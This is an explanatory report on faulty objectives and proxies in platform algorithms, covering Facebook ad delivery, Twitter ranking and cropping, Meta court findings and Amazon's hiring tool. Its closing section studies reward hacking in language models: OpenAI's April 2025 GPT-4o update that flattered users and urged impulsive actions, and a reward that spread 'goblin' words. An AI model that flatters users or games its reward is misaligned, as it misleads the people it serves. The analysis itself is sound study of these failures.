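The audits concentrated on a few systems. Google Search appeared in 67 of them, YouTube in 31 and Instagram in only two. Of the 175 studies for which language mattered, 132 used English and none used Hindi. These studies could therefore miss a faulty objective that does most of its harm in Hindi. Urman and colleagues restricted their review to platforms that anyone can use, so difficulty of access does not explain why researchers neglected some countries.

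### Job and housing ads on Facebook

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who is eligible to see an ad, and Facebook then decides which of those people actually see it. According to Facebook's documentation, it did this through an auction based on the advertiser's bid, the predicted response rate, and the ad's predicted relevance to each user. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested whether Facebook's selection could skew an audience that the advertiser had left open. They spent just over $8,500 on hundreds of ads.

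They advertised jobs in 11 occupations, with five images for each. They ran the ads at the same time, with the same budget and the same eligible audience, and asked Facebook to maximise clicks. At the extremes, the audience for lumber jobs was 90% male and 72% white, the audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female, and the audience for taxi-driver jobs was 75% Black. Among the housing ads, the estimated Black share of the audience ranged from 51% to more than 72%.

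Facebook did not report the race of an ad's audience, so the researchers inferred it. They used public voter records from North Carolina to build an audience of about 900,000 white voters from one group of regions and 890,000 Black voters from another. Facebook did report where people saw each ad, so region could stand in for race. About 10% of deliveries fell outside the chosen regions. For the housing ads, the researchers repeated the test with the races and regions swapped, which removes the effect of regional tastes. They did not do this for the job ads, so some of the racial gap there may reflect geography. Facebook reported gender directly, so the gender figures do not have this problem.

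The researchers then considered whether competition among advertisers was the cause. When they varied only the budget, the audience was more than 55% male for the smallest budgets and less than 45% male for the largest, probably because other advertisers bid more for women. But the job ads all had the same budget and faced the same competitors, so competition could not explain the differences among them.

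Ali and colleagues also tested whether Facebook was responding to early clicks. They made images of stereotypically male and female interests 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but a computer could still read the picture. Among all US users, the audience was 58% men for the "male" squares and 44% men for the "female" squares. Since people could not tell the squares apart, Facebook must have been classifying the images automatically and steering the ads accordingly.

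A black-box test can show little more than this. The researchers showed that delivery depended on the content of the ad, and they ruled out two rival explanations. But they learned from Facebook's own documents that predicted response was part of the objective. They could not see how the image classifier worked, or whether Facebook's predictions about men and women were accurate. If the predictions were accurate, comparing predicted clicks with actual clicks would have found nothing wrong, even though women were missing out on job ads.

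The study also weakens Facebook's claim, made in response to a US government lawsuit over housing ads, that the government had "no evidence" that Facebook's delivery system created discrimination. Facebook could have run the same comparison with far better data, but the experiment does not show whether it had done so.

### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

Twitter's main timeline ranked posts by predicted engagement, a proxy for what people value. Details that Twitter published in spring 2023 listed ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and staying on a post for at least two minutes. To compare engagement with what people value, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 US users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

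Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked timeline. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like them. The table compares ratings of the engagement-ranked tweets with ratings of the most recent ones, in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

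| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Users may choose to follow angry accounts, but those choices alone could not produce the difference from the recent tweets, because both sets drew on whom the user followed. The survey question tested whether users preferred the angriest posts from those accounts, and they said they did not for political tweets.

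The outsiders created a second measure by asking people about their preferences. Twitter's internal experiments had found that engagement ranking made users spend more time on the platform, so the ranking was working by the company's usual measure. The evidence that engagement was a bad proxy is limited to political tweets. Across all topics, people slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement ranking chose.

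The study also shows how a replacement proxy can go wrong. Milli and colleagues re-sorted about 20 tweets for each person by stated preference. The new timeline was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the opposing side stayed about the same. A platform would have far more tweets to choose from, so its results might differ.

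Participants came from an online work site and were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. They also rated tweets one by one, which people don't usually do when scrolling. The effects may not last. Milli and colleagues cite a longer experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on political polarisation.

Earlier research on YouTube shows the risk of inferring a system's objective from behaviour alone. Studies cited by Milli and colleagues found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. The recommendation objective was therefore not necessarily the cause of this viewing, although many people had suspected that recommendations led viewers towards extreme videos.

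### Twitter's image cropping

The complaints about Twitter's image cropping in September 2020 began when a researcher named Madland posted a picture of a Zoom call in which Zoom's software had erased a Black colleague's face. Twitter's preview of the picture showed only Madland. Other users then built test images and changed the positions of the faces.

Twitter had tested the model before launch. According to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), staff put two faces in one image, recorded which face the model preferred, and repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups. They found no racial or gender bias. For the follow-up, Yee and colleagues ran 10,000 comparisons per pair. The results below are converted from the departures from an even split reported in Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021).

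| Comparison | How often the model chose the first group |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 58% |
| White and Black people | 54% |
| White and Black women | 57% |
| White and Black men | 52% |

The first test may have found nothing because it was too small. If the true split is 54 to 46, a test with 200 comparisons has only about a one in five chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. For a split of 58 to 42, the chance is about six in ten. The follow-up also used newly collected photographs, so sample size may not be the whole explanation. Twitter had the model, the staff and enough concern to run a test, so the problem was at least partly its audit method.

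The users' evidence was weak too. In one user's 92-trial test, the model favoured Black faces. That user had placed the faces on a white background, whereas most of the photographs in Twitter's follow-up had dark backgrounds. Yee and colleagues speculate that the model was responding to contrast. When they scored each photograph separately instead of joining them, the preference for white men over Black men reversed. Users were right that the system could treat people unequally, but the claim that it favoured white faces was incomplete.

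Yee and colleagues did not confirm the complaint about women's bodies. In samples of 100 photographs per gender, no more than three crops missed the head, and these usually landed on something like the number on a sports shirt. The samples were small and came from pictures of celebrities, so they can't rule out the problem in ordinary users' photographs.

The labels may also have come from a narrow group of people. The model learned from eye-tracking experiments, whose subjects are often students on college campuses, according to Tech Brew (2021). A model could predict where those people look and still be poor at identifying what matters in a photograph.

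In May 2021, Twitter began showing photos of standard proportions uncropped in its mobile apps. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) credits this largely to the publicity around the users' tests. It also says the algorithm was completely gone by then, but that September a company spokesperson told Tech Brew that removing it was still "a work in progress".

That summer Twitter released the model and cropping code for a one-week contest, offering rewards to people who found further harms. Twitter (2021) acknowledged that companies sometimes learn of such harms only after they have reached the public. The prizes totalled just $7,000, according to Tech Brew (2021). Engadget's *Twitter's AI bounty program reveals bias toward young, pretty white people* reports that Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student, found that the model favoured slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned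 faces. Other entrants found that it tended to crop out elderly and disabled people and was biased against Arabic writing.

Twitter's own staff had concentrated on race and gender, the subjects of the original complaints. The contest brought in people who looked for other problems and gave them better tools than a black-box tester has. It was also fairly safe for Twitter, because the company had already decided to rely less on the model.

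### Why users find faults that experts miss

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "everyday auditing" for cases in which people detect and investigate a system's harmful behaviour while using it normally. The paper collects 15 examples, including the Twitter case and one in which a group of business owners suspected that Yelp was hiding good reviews of firms that did not advertise.

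Users are more likely than developers to encounter rare faults because they use a system far more often than developers test it. A fault that appears once in 100,000 uses has about a 10% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests. If people use the system ten million times a day, the fault will appear about 100 times daily. Whether anyone recognises it often depends on who sees it.

One product team spent many months reducing gender and racial bias in software that wrote image captions. After launch, users complained that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". A Persian-speaking engineer noticed that Google Translate turned "condolences" into "congratulations" when the message was for people in certain countries, such as Lebanon. An English-speaking tester could have missed the error. Hiring more testers would not necessarily have helped, since crowdworkers usually perform set tasks outside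 their normal use of a product, as Shen and colleagues point out.

Several of the "everyday" auditors were specialists as well as users, including Sweeney, a professor who began her study after an ordinary search linked her own name to an arrest record. Shen and colleagues started with prominent cases they already knew and searched news and social media for more, so their collection shows how users find faults, but not how often they do or how often their suspicions are wrong.

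Everyday auditing works best when one person can see that an output is wrong, such as a bad crop of a photograph they know. But a woman who never sees an ad for a lumber job has no reason to suspect anything. Detecting that kind of harm requires comparing what many people are shown, which is why Ali and colleagues had to buy ads.

### Barriers to testing and access under EU law

Platforms commonly prohibit fake accounts and automated data collection in their terms of service. Researchers who wanted to test hiring websites with fake profiles brought *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), in which a US federal court held that breaking such terms is not in itself a computer crime. Platforms can still close accounts or sue. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political ads with data donated by volunteers. Companies can also withdraw technical access.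 Milli and colleagues obtained their chronological timelines through a Twitter data service, and Twitter ended general free access to that service later in 2023.

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets some researchers request data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who meet certain conditions, including some at non-profit organisations, can request data that is already publicly visible on a service. Researchers affiliated with a research organisation can also apply for internal data. A national regulator vets these applicants, and the platform can ask for changes to a request if it does not hold the data or if access would endanger security or trade secrets.

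Researchers have been able to request internal data since 29 October 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules took effect. The rules' examples of data they may request include the results of A/B tests, in which a company compares versions of a feature on real users. These results could show which measure a platform used to judge success and how other measures changed at the same time, both of which a black-box tester can only guess.

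Compliance with the older duty to share public data has been poor. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this data too burdensome to obtain. In December it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access.

Even if platforms fully complied with the law, researchers could use internal data only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to fundamental rights or elections, or what platforms do to reduce them. Regulators can order a platform to explain the design and logic of its algorithms, but researchers cannot. The law also does not cover a hospital's risk score or an employer's screening software, where a faulty proxy can determine who gets care or a job.

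## Internal documents and what developers already knew

Outside tests can reveal a harm without showing whether anyone at the company had already seen it. Memos, leaked presentations and trial exhibits can show whether nobody at the developer knew that the objective was faulty, or whether people knew and the company left it in place. Better testing would help if nobody knew, but if a data scientist had already reported the fault to managers, the obstacle is how they respond.

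"The company knew" can mean that one researcher suspected a fault, that a team had measured it, or that the chief executive had heard about it and decided against fixing it. Facebook's documents contain examples of all three.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour posts that led friends and family to interact. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), published in The Wall Street Journal, drew on internal memos and training videos to describe a less publicised motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared people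 would eventually stop using Facebook.

Facebook's stated target was stronger relationships and greater well-being. As a proxy, it scored posts by their "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without added text or a reply to an invitation earned five. A comment, message, reshare or RSVP that counted as significant earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points according to whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

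Those weights don't distinguish a friendly comment from a furious one. A BuzzFeed list of things that white people are "guilty of saying" drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments alone were worth 480,000 likes, before any multipliers.

The ranking also had a component called "downstream MSI", which ranked a post higher if the algorithm predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. A post could therefore rank higher because people who did not know its author were expected to argue about it.

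Some employees had doubts even before the 2018 change. In 2017, Facebook had begun counting each emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* quotes a staff member's early warning that this could produce a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content". In the summer of 2018, data scientists repeatedly surveyed users, which gave Facebook a measure separate from engagement, and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. On engagement alone, the change looked like a success. Facebook's tests that August showed that the new ranking had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day.

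An outsider, BuzzFeed's chief executive Jonah Peretti, also reached this diagnosis. In the autumn of 2018 he emailed a senior Facebook official to say that MSI ranking was not rewarding meaningful interactions and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. He had worked this out from BuzzFeed's numbers and from how other publishers' posts performed. He also had a commercial grievance, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. Facebook's data scientists flagged his complaints in a memo and wrote that their approach had had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

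Facebook's internal evidence was uneven. In April 2019, two of its researchers reported that a Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. The team blamed the algorithm, but it had a reason to blame someone else for its attack posts. Researchers heard similar complaints in Spain, Taiwan and India, which makes the pattern more believable but doesn't show how large it was. Early tests gave better evidence. When Facebook reduced downstream MSI for civic and health information, less false content spread. Only the company could have run these tests, but they measured false content, so they can't show how much angrier the ranking had made people.

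Staff proposed several remedies.

| Proposal | What happened |
|---|---|
| Limit "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster (April 2019) | Hagey and Horwitz report no decision |
| Reduce downstream MSI for civic and health posts | Facebook adopted it in spring 2020 |
| Make similar changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar | Under way by April 2020 |
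| Extend the reduction to other kinds of content | Zuckerberg declined to do so broadly in April 2020, but was open to testing |
| Put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts | Facebook expanded tests in August 2021 |

Anna Stepanov, who led the team behind the broader proposal, summarised Zuckerberg's position for colleagues: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Her memo is a second-hand account of the meeting, but if it is accurate, the condition was almost impossible to meet. If MSI overvalues posts that start fights, any change that stops promoting those posts will lower MSI, and a more effective change will lower it further. Facebook's staff had found the fault using a second measure, but the company still judged the fix by its effect on MSI.

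Facebook disputed the larger story. Its spokesman Andy Stone pointed out that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to track and reduce such problems. Both points are fair, but neither explains the April 2020 decision. The internal research also found benefits, since posts from close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users.

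The public learned about the problem in stages. A 2019 report, cited by Nieman Lab (2021), found that the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns, and that "angry" was the dominant reaction on many pages. These effects were therefore public two years before the memos. The Journal published its account in September 2021. Frances Haugen, a Facebook product manager turned whistleblower, had given the records to Congress, where she testified that October, and Gizmodo reports that hundreds of journalists later obtained them. Her disclosure added evidence that staff had traced these effects to the objective and that Zuckerberg had limited the remedy.

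### Court findings on Meta, YouTube and TikTok

Lawsuits have since brought out many more documents from Meta, Facebook's parent company. Their legal status affects how much they prove. A complaint is one side's account, and a settlement leaves that account untested. A jury can find a company liable without explaining which employees knew what. A judge's written findings are more useful here because they set out the evidence the judge accepted, though a higher court can overturn the judgment.

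The most detailed ruling is the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). New Mexico had sued Meta in 2023 over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act, and Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard further evidence without a jury. In August he found that Meta had built features to optimise engagement and that they harmed teenagers. In a heading he wrote that Meta "knowingly designed" its platforms this way.

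He relied partly on Meta's own research:

- Witnesses described an internal report which showed that Meta was aware by 2018 that features such as autoplay and endless scroll were "addictive-like".
- In June 2019 an internal document reported that teenagers made up 26% of the people whom Instagram recommended to groomers, meaning adults who cultivate children in order to abuse them.
- An August 2022 presentation reported that 18.3% of teenagers using Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use.
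- A June 2023 presentation noted that "teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms".

The 2019 document gives an unusually clear description of a faulty proxy. An adult who follows children's accounts is likely to engage with more of them, so recommending those accounts tends to raise engagement, the measure the algorithm was built to increase. Meta's staff had found in tests that the algorithm recommended similar accounts to people who followed minors' accounts.

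The other documents are weaker evidence about the objective. A count of teenagers with signs of problematic use does not show that ranking caused that use. Meta's experts testified that studies have not definitively shown that social media causes mental-health harm, but Biedscheid considered their analysis too restrictive. He also found that Meta's platforms benefit many people and that rival companies share responsibility. Meta plans to appeal, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters*.

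Meta published reports on harmful content, but Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, testified that they measured the company's success against its own ability to detect problems and did not show how common those problems were. If he is right, the reports had the same weakness as circular validation, since harmful content that Meta's systems failed to detect could not lower its reported success.

Biedscheid found harm but did not order Meta to change its ranking objective. He reasoned that restricting recommendations, autoplay and endless scroll only on Meta's platforms could damage the company unfairly while its competitors kept using them. The restrictions might also conflict with free-speech protections and with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. He did order Meta to limit notifications to teenagers, hide their "like" counts by default and stop recommending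 their accounts to unconnected adults. He also credited Meta with significantly improving its protections for teenagers during the lawsuit. A company that changed its objective voluntarily would face the same competitive disadvantage, which may be part of why Meta had not done so.

A separate New Mexico case produced a larger penalty but is weaker evidence about proxies. In October 2026 Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over 26 deceptive statements. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports the judge's finding that Facebook kept making promises after its employees warned that it could not keep them. Those promises concerned matters such as privacy and hate speech, so the ruling supports the claim that Facebook did not heed internal warnings, but it does not show that staff had identified the problem with the ranking. Meta argued that the state had never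 shown that any New Mexican saw or relied on the statements.

The courts have established much less about what YouTube's and TikTok's staff knew. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman by designing addictive services. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports that both companies have appealed. The verdict concerns design and liability and doesn't establish when anyone at YouTube noticed a fault in its recommendation objective.

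The main TikTok ruling cited in the New Mexico judgment is a 2025 decision by Nevada's highest court, which allowed the state to proceed with a claim that TikTok knowingly built addictive features. The court ruled that federal law did not block the claim, but it did not decide whether the claim was true.

Another set of claims against Meta will probably stay untested. Law360's *'Profits Won'* reports that more than two dozen states told a federal jury in California that Meta had hidden what it knew about harm to young people's mental health, while Meta called its safety practices best-in-class. In August 2026 the judge approved a settlement of about $17 billion, which ended the trial before a verdict.

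### Amazon's recruiting model

Amazon's staff found a similar fault in the company's recruiting software and stopped using it. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Jeffrey Dastin, Reuters, 2018) draws on five people familiar with the project. A team had been building the software since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. It learned from résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The software penalised the word "women's" and marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges.

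Engineers edited the programs to treat those terms neutrally, but the models could still have discriminated in other ways. Executives eventually lost hope in the project, both because of the bias and because the software recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, while Reuters' sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone.

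Amazon was both the developer and the customer. It would employ the people the software picked, so a bad proxy would hurt the company directly, and it lost little revenue by abandoning an experimental tool. At Facebook, a broader fix threatened the measure that executives treated as a sign of the business's health. The contrast fits the incentive explanation, although two companies are a small sample and an experimental hiring tool is easier to abandon than a News Feed with billions of users.

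Amazon corrected the fault without publishing it. If nobody had spoken to Reuters, this case would be missing from the record, as the selection account predicts. The people who spoke described a fault that insiders had already found, so a list of scandals that credited Reuters with the discovery would be wrong.

### Twitter's study of political amplification

Twitter, by contrast, published evidence of an uneven effect before it could explain or correct it. *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (2021), by Huszár, Ktena and colleagues from Twitter and academia, used an experiment the company had been running since it introduced its ranked timeline in 2016. The experiment kept a random group of users on a timeline without algorithmic ranking. The researchers compared how far politicians' tweets reached in that group and among users with the ranked timeline.

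In six of the seven countries studied, all but Germany, Twitter's ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In Canada, ranking increased the reach of Liberal politicians' tweets by 43% and of Conservatives' by 167%. Twitter had randomly assigned users to a ranked or chronological feed, so the difference in reach can't be due to which users prefer a chronological feed. Outsiders who later tested Twitter's ranking had to recruit volunteers and reconstruct the chronological feed themselves.

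The study did not identify the cause of the pattern, and Twitter acknowledged that it did not know the cause either. Right-leaning politicians may have written posts that drew more replies, or their followers may have been more active. A ranking based on predicted engagement would promote their posts in either case. Unequal amplification also does not prove that the objective was misspecified, because some users may have wanted to see more of those posts. Twitter's timeline still ranked posts by predicted engagement in 2023.

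Publishing was probably easier for Twitter than for Facebook, because the finding contradicted a common accusation that Twitter suppressed conservatives and did not show that executives had rejected a remedy. Still, Twitter's publication shows that developers can also publish awkward findings about ranking.

### Where the failures occurred

The four cases with enough evidence about employees' knowledge are sorted below.

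| Case | Noticing | Diagnosis | Publication | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's MSI ranking | Staff had early doubts in 2017; surveys found a problem in 2018 | Staff and BuzzFeed's chief executive | A public report on symptoms in 2019; a whistleblower's documents in 2021 | Partial, from 2020 |
| Meta's engagement features for teenagers | Staff, by 2018 | Staff in part; a judge in 2026 | Most fully in court | Partial; the court left ranking alone |
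| Amazon's recruiting model | Staff, by 2015 | Staff | Reuters, through unnamed sources, in 2018 | Amazon abandoned the model by early 2017 |
| Twitter's political amplification | Staff and academic collaborators | Nobody | Twitter, in 2021 | None by 2023 |

Employees noticed the problem in all four cases. In three, the company did not publish its main findings, and in three it corrected the problem only partly or not at all. These cases show that developers sometimes see such faults, and staff at Facebook and Amazon also diagnosed them. Finding out why warnings fail to change decisions would require interviews with development teams, because memos seldom record why their readers ignored them.

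But relying on internal documents nearly guarantees that all four cases will be ones where the developer noticed the fault, because a memo about a fault exists only if somebody noticed it. A team that never questioned its proxy leaves no such memo for a whistleblower to copy or a court to admit. Internal documents can therefore prove that a developer knew, but they are poor evidence of how often developers don't know. A leak would miss a case like the health-cost algorithm, whose manufacturer had the necessary data but apparently never made the comparison.

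Haugen also chose which documents to copy, and journalists chose what to report from them. Coverage of the emoji weights shows how much the journalists' choice can matter. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, led with the angry reaction, although all of the new reactions had the same weight. The Cato Institute objected that people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so the extra points mostly promoted posts that people loved. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* argued that the framing misled readers into thinking Facebook had set out to promote anger. Neither criticism refutes the staff warnings, but both show how an accurate detail can suggest a worse motive than the documents support.

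Lawyers look for documents that help to prove or rebut a claim of harm, so they have little reason to introduce a proxy fault that engineers quietly fixed before launch. Defendants choose exhibits too, and the 2022 presentation on problematic use is in the New Mexico record as a defence exhibit. Some material never reaches the court, because legal privilege lets a company withhold communications with its lawyers. The judge in the states' case raised concerns about how Meta was handling this privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Former employees may be unable to supply what is missing. Sarah Wynn-Williams, once a policy director at Facebook, has sued Meta for using an arbitrator to stop her disclosing what she describes as corporate misconduct.

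## Faulty reward signals in language models and who noticed them

Facebook's memos and Meta's research reached the public through a whistleblower and the courts. Developers of language models have sometimes published their own accounts of faulty reward signals, in one case a week after launching the model. In these post-mortems, developers can explain what the signal rewarded, what the tests measured and who objected. But a company has reasons to present its own conduct favorably, so other accounts matter where they exist.

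Many of these faults are reward hacking, a term NIST uses for training in which a model converges on an unintended solution that earns a high reward.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea "has potential". The example comes from *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

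The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Someone asks about a poor business idea. The primary signal scores a candid answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.4 points higher. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the candid answer leads by

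0.2 × (1 − w) − 0.4 × w = 0.2 − 0.6w

Training favours candour until w passes one-third. Suppose the developer tries two new signals, each with a weight of 0.2 and each favouring flattery by 0.4 points. Either one alone leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.08, but together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.04. A team that tested each signal separately would approve both. OpenAI's early assessment was similar. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the combination may have contributed to sycophancy.

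Lambert (2025) infers some of the technical detail in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*. Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, so Lambert thinks OpenAI trained a separate model to predict these ratings, and that this signal was too easy to exploit. He also quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Someone who asks about their own plan to open a café, for example, is poorly placed to judge whether the answer's praise is deserved.

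Most of OpenAI's checks before launch looked good. Its offline tests covered subjects such as maths, coding and personality, but none of the tests it used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. In A/B tests, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and their usage. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. If flattery makes people rate a chatbot highly and come back to it, ratings and usage will improve as the model becomes more sycophantic.

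Some OpenAI staff noticed signs of the problem before the public did. The company asks experienced model designers to spend time talking to each new model, a step it calls a "vibe check". By OpenAI's account, these testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but some were concerned about the model's tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more specifically that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to prolong conversations and praise users. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts are compatible if the team discussed the problem in Slack without recording it as a formal test result.

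OpenAI launched the model anyway because the users in the A/B test had liked it. Complaints began immediately. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI staff traced the problem to the training that same Monday, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Teams examined what had gone into the update and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Outsiders could see the flattery but could not have established its cause from the chatbot's answers alone. Even OpenAI's own staff gave different public explanations. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes one model designer who blamed a system message with "unintended behavior effects", while the head of model behaviour said the company "didn't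 bake in enough nuance" when using feedback.

### Why OpenAI overruled its testers

Lambert attributes the decision to researchers' habit of trusting what they can measure. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check, nearly all of which looked strong. He also argues that many people at leading labs use carefully written prompts or special model versions, so their experience differs from the average user's.

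The incentive explanation has some support too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure for the product team. Lambert says that people who train model behaviour at several labs told him they were not thinking about retention at all. Both reports may be accurate, because the people who train a model and the people who approve its release can have different goals. OpenAI's quick reversal suggests it had no strong wish to keep this particular update.

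The reversal was incomplete. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, validated users less. That October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5%.

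A lack of access explains little here. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its rival Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of its launch process. In 2020, OpenAI staff had debated the risks of letting Replika, a companion chatbot app, use the company's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who then worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

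Some signs of trouble looked like praise. In March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. A company that counted complaints would have missed these emails. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. At that time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for problems like fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for psychological distress.

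After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and would block a launch over behavioural problems even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it might let volunteers try some models before release. But volunteers can object to flattery only if they notice it, and many people in the original A/B test evidently enjoyed it.

### Creature words in GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

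OpenAI's next detailed account of a faulty reward was *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff began checking for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which the company did not find especially alarming.

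Users and staff noticed a bigger increase in the words with GPT-5.4. This time the analysts found that they were concentrated in responses to people who had selected ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. That setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Per response, it mentioned "goblin" about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT.

The personality's instructions to be playful might have been enough to produce the goblins. To test whether training had also contributed, staff compared training outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with others written for the same task. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with those words higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets audited. Because the comparison held the task fixed, the difference in scores pointed to the reward rather than to questions about folklore.

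OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as training continued, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the instructions. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward favours playful answers, some of which happen to contain goblins, so the model produces more goblins. Developers then reuse some of the model's answers as examples for later training, and the next model starts out with the same tendency.

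Small preferences can grow quickly this way. If, hypothetically, goblins appeared in 0.1% of answers and each round of training doubled the share, they would appear in 1.6% after four rounds. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the training data for GPT-5.5. Its search also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins, and it filtered creature words out of training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had already started. Employees who tested that model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed the goblins immediately, and the company added an instruction to suppress them.

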